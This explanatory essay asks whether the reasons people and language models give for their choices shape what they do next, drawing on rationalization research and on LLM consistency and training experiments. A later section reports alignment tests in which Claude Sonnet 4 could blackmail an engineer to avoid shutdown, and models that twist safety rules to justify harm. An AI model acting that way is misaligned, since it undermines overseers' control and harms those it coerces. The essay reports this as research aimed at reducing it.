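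Cushman extends the argument to desires. A tennis player who habitually rushes to the net after serving might say that she wanted to attack while her opponent was off balance. If she adopts this as a goal, she can plan for it in situations the habit doesn't cover. In a commentary published with the article, Berthelette and Kalbach doubt that habits need rationalizing. They argue that a habit usually serves the purpose for which the person formed it, so the person already had the relevant belief and desire.

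Other critics dispute the evidence. Stafford does so in general terms in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, and a commentary by Dahl and Waltzer examines particular cases. In one study that Cushman cites, people liked a holiday destination more after researchers tricked them into thinking they had chosen it, but Dahl and Waltzer point out that the average increase was 0.08 on a six-point scale. They also report that most of the Fijian mothers interviewed said the forbidden foods were risky for their babies. The mothers may have inferred this from the taboo, as Cushman suggests, or someone may have told them. Either way, the interviews do not show people following a norm without reasons and inventing the reasons later.

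Dahl and Waltzer conclude that rationalization is rare and mostly limited to choices between similar options. The face-swap experiments mostly fit this description. The political experiments fit it less well because answers on opposite sides of a scale are not similar options. However, people were less confident about the answers whose reversal they accepted.

Altay and Mercier challenge Cushman's explanation most directly. They think rationalization serves a person's reputation, and they cite evidence that people rationalize less when their actions are private, which would be odd if rationalization were meant to improve their own reasoning. They also describe experiments in which people who had to justify a decision made a worse choice that was easier to defend. In one, having to give reasons made participants in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and participants in the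 United States less likely to do so, which matches what each culture approves of.

On their account, a rationalization persuades people because it commits the speaker. By giving one, she conveys that she shares her listeners' values, chose on that basis and will do so again. The reason would be worth little to listeners if they did not expect her to act on it again, and a speaker who breaks the commitment loses their trust. Thomas and Sarnecka similarly suggest that the main benefit of rationalization is to make people more predictable, and so more attractive as partners. They add that it sometimes leads to more adaptive decisions by making beliefs less accurate. Yong, Li and Kanazawa, in *Not So Much Rational but Rationalizing*, also think people put coherence ahead of accuracy.

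Cushman sees the social and individual explanations as compatible, and both could be partly right. But they differ about what a person gains by sticking to an invented reason. If Cushman is right, the person tends to gain a true belief or a useful goal. If Altay and Mercier are right, the person gains other people's trust, and even a false or useless reason could earn that trust if listeners accept it.

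### Committed to the reason or to the choice

After saying she picked A for leadership experience, the manager could be consistent in two ways. She could commit to her reason by giving leadership experience proper weight whenever a job calls for it, even if this later favours someone over A. Or she could go on thinking well of A, which is choice-supportive bias and could entrench her mistake if A turns out to be the weaker candidate.

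The experiments with swapped choices mainly measured the second kind of consistency. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose again between the same faces, and Strandberg and colleagues asked again about the same political statements. To find out whether the reason itself influenced later choices, researchers would need to change the options. For instance, they could ask someone who had praised a swapped-in face for its dark hair to choose between new faces, and see whether she now favoured dark hair more than before.

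In everyday life, the difference shows when a reason becomes inconvenient. Ellis and Schwitzgebel, in another commentary on Cushman's article, describe Dana, whose newsagent gives her $20 in change instead of $1. She tells herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that he sold her a damp one last week, so she keeps the money. If she saw another customer do the same, she would think it was plainly wrong. She uses her reasons to permit what she wants to do, but wouldn't apply them to anyone else. If someone refuted them, Ellis and Schwitzgebel argue, she would probably find others, and the argument would never address the self-interest behind her decision.

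D'Cruz, also replying to Cushman, describes how this can harm the person who does it. A scientist whose colleagues think her research programme is unsound may tell herself that they can't grasp her originality. If she comes to believe this, she will discount the criticism that could have saved her career. Her explanation is especially hard to correct because she will take disagreement as further evidence that she is right.

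"I hire for leadership experience" is easier to correct because it applies to each new applicant, so colleagues can notice when the manager ignores it. Holding her to it improves her decisions only if leadership matters for the job, regardless of how she came to give that reason. If the next hire will work alone, she should drop the criterion, though colleagues who value consistency above everything might wrongly criticise her for doing so.

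Someone can sincerely commit to a good reason and still be influenced by the original cause of their choice. If coming first makes an applicant's experience look more impressive, the manager could conscientiously weigh leadership in every case and still favour whoever is at the top of the pile. The self-regulation McGeer describes could help the manager, but only once she suspects that the order matters. She could then shuffle the applications or ask a colleague to read them in reverse.

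## Whether a model's stated reasons shape what it does next

The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that AI explanations, unlike the reasons a manager gives her colleagues, don't affect later decisions. He is responding to people who defend opaque AI systems by arguing that humans are opaque too, since we also invent reasons after the fact. Peters agrees that we do, but he appeals to the mindshaping view, which holds that people tend to live up to the reasons they give.

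He contrasts this with a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. A second program explains the predictions by citing a prisoner's age, but the system relied on ethnicity, which correlates with age in the records. The explanation stays wrong until a programmer corrects it, whereas an official who had wrongly cited age could start relying on it.

Peters argues that people mostly live up to the reasons they state. Part of his evidence is that people seldom accuse one another of acting against those reasons, but this is weak evidence because few of us see enough of anyone's decisions to notice when they do. He also cites the experiments with swapped faces and political answers, but those mainly show people keeping to a choice or position.

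Peters's claim about AI depends on the explaining program being separate from the deciding program and unable to alter it. He adds that letting it do so would defeat the purpose, since people use the deciding program, the more complex of the two, for its accuracy. In a language model, by contrast, the same network makes the choice and explains it, and the explanation is normally in the transcript when the model makes its next choice in that conversation. A stated reason could therefore affect what the model does next, and researchers can test whether it does.

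### What a commitment would involve

The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that giving a reason changes what the speaker is answerable for. As Muhammad (2026) summarises it in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, a speaker takes on commitments, can lose the right to them when they conflict with something else she accepts, and is bound by how she repairs or withdraws what she said. If a model's stated reason for picking applicant A is that A has led teams, the model is committed to leadership counting in A's favour. It can still pick someone without leadership experience next time, since other reasons may outweigh leadership. But if its later answer calls leadership irrelevant to the same job, it has to withdraw one of the two statements or explain the difference.

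Muhammad applied this standard to one short answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He restated the issue in morally loaded terms, then told the model to assume a research finding that contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but in Muhammad's judgement it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". Because this is a close reading of a single answer, it illustrates the standard better than it shows how models perform in general.

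Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models do not have commitments. On this view, a commitment requires an agent that takes its actions as its own and whose thoughts mean something to it. A person who makes a promise understands what she has bound herself to and can recognise when she has failed. A thermometer that reads 22°C when the room is colder has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake of its own, and its reading is about temperature only because people use it that way. Keshet likens language models to the thermometer, and adds that picking a token at random from a list of probabilities makes the output vary but does not make the model its author.

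Keshet's supporting claim that sampling plays no part in training is too broad. It is true of the stage in which a model learns to predict human text, but developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. What a model has said can therefore change how it behaves later. That doesn't make its statements commitments in Keshet's sense, but a statement can influence conduct without being a commitment, as a shopping list influences what its owner buys.

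"Living up to a reason" could mean three things for a model. Suppose a model says it picked candidate A for leadership, and the employer then asks it to fill a second vacancy. If the model gives leadership more weight because its earlier answer is still in the conversation, it is being consistent with visible text. If it does the same in a new conversation without the earlier answer, it has a lasting disposition. If it ignores leadership and therefore owes the employer a retraction or an explanation, it is responsible for what it said.

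### Keeping to an answer in the same conversation

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether a model's answers stay consistent with text visible to it. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two figures was the latitude of a given city. In the next message they gave it advice from a fictitious language model and said how often that model was right. The advice agreed with Gemma's answer, contradicted it or was blanked out. Gemma then gave a final answer. In half of the conditions its first answer remained visible, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx".

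Gemma changed its original answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it could not. The table also includes results for contradictory advice alone and for two further experiments.

| Experiment | Changed answer, original hidden | Changed answer, original visible |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities, all advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Real cities, contradictory advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
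| Invented cities, with all the facts in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Original answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Some of the difference in the first row could be harmless. A model that can't see its first answer has to answer again, and because its output is partly random, it will sometimes choose the other option. But the researchers also measured the probability the model gave to its original choice, calibrated against its accuracy. Seeing the first answer raised that probability by about 21 percentage points, even though that answer contained no new information about the city.

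Simple copying doesn't explain the effect either, because Gemma still took the question into account. In another experiment, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma then abandoned the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its own.

In the last row of the table, the visible answer was attributed to a different model of similar size, and seeing it made no significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is driven to be consistent with itself. A more cautious reading is that it responds to being told that an answer is its own. The experiment changed the authorship stated in the prompt, so it doesn't show that the model could recognise its own work. Models also sometimes accept false claims about what they chose.

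This consistency also gives way easily under contradiction. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

so it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average about 2.6 times as far as the rule required when the advice was contradictory. With the answer visible, it still moved twice as far, once the researchers had allowed for the boost from seeing it. An employer who objects to a model's choice may therefore find that it abandons the choice too readily, whatever it has just said in its defence.

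Kumaran and colleagues found the same preference for a visible answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview, but it is not a fixed feature of language models. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models that credited more good features to options they had chosen. Some of the 2,500 training examples required judging the same feature as part of a chosen option and as part of a rejected one. The training reduced the bias by more than 80% on a memory task and more than 90% on an evaluation task. If developers can train a model to stop favouring its past choices, the original tendency is weak evidence that the model is bound by them.

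### GPT-4o's essays about Vladimir Putin

The model had written only a letter in the latitude experiments. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a whole essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him as a leader. They adapted the method from psychology experiments in which people argue for a view they don't hold and then drift towards it. Before the ratings, they told the model to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge. It still rated Putin much higher after writing a favourable essay than after a critical one.

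A second study, with 900 runs, varied whether the model had a choice. In some runs the researchers ordered it to write one kind of essay. In others they said it could choose freely, but that they already had plenty of one kind and the other would be more useful. The gap between ratings after favourable and critical essays was 3.2 standard deviations when the model was ordered and 4.2 when it was told it could choose. In a check where Claude 3.5 rated the essays, their quality didn't explain the difference.

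Lehr and colleagues emphasise that these gaps are far larger than those in experiments with people, but the gaps are measured in standard deviations, and ratings may vary much less between runs of one model than between different people. A modest shift can therefore look very large. Offering the model a choice raised its ratings after favourable essays by about one standard deviation but lowered them after critical essays by only a quarter of one. The researchers attribute this difference to a slight tendency for the offer to raise all the ratings, and their main analysis found that choice strengthened the shift in both directions.

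They accept that part of the shift may be a simple context effect, in which favourable text makes further favourable text more likely. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, think such effects are enough to explain all of it. They repeated the first study in three ways, with the essay sometimes written by the model and sometimes supplied in the user's message. In every version, the ratings moved towards the essay's position, whether or not the model had written it.

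This counts against treating the basic shift as loyalty to the model's own words. It doesn't explain why offering the model a choice made the shift larger, because Cummins and colleagues didn't repeat that part. They argue that small changes in a prompt often affect models in odd ways, and that nothing shows this change to be different. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that new data invalidate the critics' evidence, and that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics the human pattern, not that it is sentient.

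*When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) reports that a study across many laboratories failed to reproduce the human pattern, so that pattern is itself uncertain. Offering the model a choice also adds words to the prompt, including the statement that one kind of essay would be more useful. To test whether the model was responding to having made the choice itself, researchers could keep those words but say that another model had made the choice and written the essay.

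Authorship seems to matter in the latitude experiments and much less in the Putin ones, perhaps because the letter "b" carries almost no information apart from whose answer it was, whereas an essay full of praise can influence what follows whoever wrote it. After a self-explanation such as "I picked A because A has led teams", the model might weigh leadership more because it is presented as the model's own reason, because any sentence about leadership would make it more salient, or both.

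### Changing the reason and keeping the choice

In both sets of experiments, models kept to a choice or position. Gemma gave no reasons and GPT-4o's essays gave many for the same side, so neither design can show whether a particular stated reason guides a different choice later. Wu found that some models rejected false attributions more often when they had written out their reasons. This finding has the same limit, because the reasons helped the models keep a choice they had already made.

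A direct test would keep the choice fixed and change only the reason. Suppose applicant A has both led teams and earned a relevant degree. The employer prepares two transcripts in which the model picks A, one explaining the choice by leadership and the other by the degree. After each transcript, the employer asks the model to choose between two new applicants, C, who has led teams, and D, who has the degree. If, say, the model picked C in 70 of 100 runs after the leadership explanation and 45 of 100 after the degree explanation, the stated reason would have shifted the later choice by 25 percentage points.

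The employer would then repeat the test with the same explanations attributed to a colleague. If the difference stayed at 25 points, the model would be responding to what it had read about the job, as it might to any instruction. If the difference fell to 5 points, most of the effect would depend on the reason being presented as the model's own.

Two further comparisons would show whether the model was applying its stated reason. The employer could ask it to choose between A and E, who has led larger teams and is otherwise similar. A model that applied its stated reason would tend to pick E, while one that was only sticking to its earlier choice would tend to pick A. The employer could also describe a job that involves working alone. Leadership should then lose most of its influence on the choice. If it didn't, the model would be repeating a word from the transcript without regard to why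 leadership had been a reason.

Doing well on all of these would show only that a model is consistent while its explanation is in its context. Ordinary use doesn't change a model's parameters, so a new conversation won't include the explanation unless the service has stored it and adds it to the prompt. A stated reason can create a lasting disposition only if the text is used in training.

### Training on conduct and training on reasons

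In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared training on good conduct alone with training on good conduct and the reasons for it. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions in fictional tests that gave it a motive and an opportunity. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests.

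The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to think carefully about the role of AI agents, and deleted those instructions before training. The assistant again resisted temptation in every transcript, but was more likely to discuss its ethics and values. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%. The researchers had turned off the model's separate hidden reasoning, so the "reasoning" here is the explanation a user would see.

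| Extra training data | Approximate size (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with more ethical explanation | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

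The result from the advice conversations is more striking because the user faced the dilemma and the model only talked about it, yet the training changed what the model did when it could act. A model trained this way also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct than models trained on the temptation scenarios. Most of the benefit came from a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have.

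Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The comparison supports this only in part, because the extra instructions and the rewriting could have changed more than just the explanations. For example, an assistant told to be transparent may also act more openly, such as by reporting a problem instead of leaving it alone. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since the results were similar when the researchers cut the datasets they retested to 8,000 transcripts each. A cleaner test would train one model on the improved transcripts and another on the same transcripts with the explanations removed.

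The method shows how an incomplete explanation can become useful. In the training transcripts, the assistant gave ethical reasons for its conduct, but an instruction deleted from the transcripts had helped produce those reasons. Someone who read only the transcripts would have missed part of the cause. Training on these transcripts still made a later model act more in line with the stated reasons. The case resembles that of the manager who begins to hire for leadership after falsely claiming to have done so, except that here the developers chose the reasons and trained the model to act on them.

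### The same preferences for different reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing the reason while keeping the behavior fixed. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents explaining why an AI system would prefer some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The documents for one copy attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and those for the other to a liking for American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations expressing these preferences.

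The first model generalised to preferring cheaper options in unrelated areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both had been trained on the same cheese conversations, so the difference must have come from the documents. The documents also had less effect without the cheese training, which suggests that the models had connected the preferences with the reasons for them. On Sehon's view, adjusting to new circumstances in this way is evidence of acting for a goal.

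But researchers, not the models, wrote these reasons, in documents about how a model should behave, and the models learned them before they learned the preferences. The result shows that reasons in training text can shape what a model learns from examples. It doesn't show whether a reason that a model invents after its own choice would work as well. That could depend on how often the model gives that reason and what else the training rewards.

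Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a set of rules for AI conduct. The first stated five rules, the second added the values behind them, and the third expanded the rules into a detailed list as long as the second version. Both longer versions led to better behaviour in new situations, so giving reasons was not the only thing that helped. Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing models from twisting their safety rules to justify a harmful act, which is itself a kind of rationalization. In one model, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

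The effects can also last through further training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model on documents about the constitution and then used reinforcement learning to train it for harmlessness. The improvement from the documents survived, and the two kinds of training reinforced each other. Together these studies are good evidence that training on reasons can give a model a lasting disposition, but not that a model acquires one by explaining itself to an employer during ordinary work.

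### Who answers for a broken commitment

A model can have a lasting disposition to act on a reason without being responsible for having given it. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with these methods. They take this to mean that the model is not fully attached to the character it was trained to have. A model can thus learn which reasons Claude is supposed to act on without reliably presenting them as its own.

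Closing that gap would not satisfy Keshet, who argues that even closely matching a person's behaviour doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. If commitment requires that kind of meaning, none of these experiments could establish commitment. McGeer's account requires that people live up to what they say and take steps when they fall short, which is easier to observe. A model could make some progress towards that standard, for instance by noticing that a new choice conflicts with its earlier reason, withdrawing the choice or the reason unprompted, and choosing differently afterwards. Keshet claims that a model which defends keeping promises in one context and breaking them in another has no capacity to reconcile the two. Researchers could test part of this claim by putting both statements in one transcript.

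Even if a model reconciled its statements within a transcript, it would still fall short of what Peters has in mind. When colleagues criticise the manager for ignoring her own criterion, she can remember the criticism next month and has a reputation to lose. An employer who criticises a model may get an apology and a better second choice, but the same model normally starts a new conversation without the apology or the reason that prompted it. The evidence so far doesn't show that models bear responsibility for their explanations. Keshet places that responsibility with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them.

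Peters warns that AI that gives reasons may earn trust it doesn't deserve, because people are used to speakers who try to act on the reasons they give. An employer who hears "I picked A because A has led teams" may expect the model to look for leadership in the next round. If leadership matters for the job, the employer should write it into the instructions for that round and check the model's choices.
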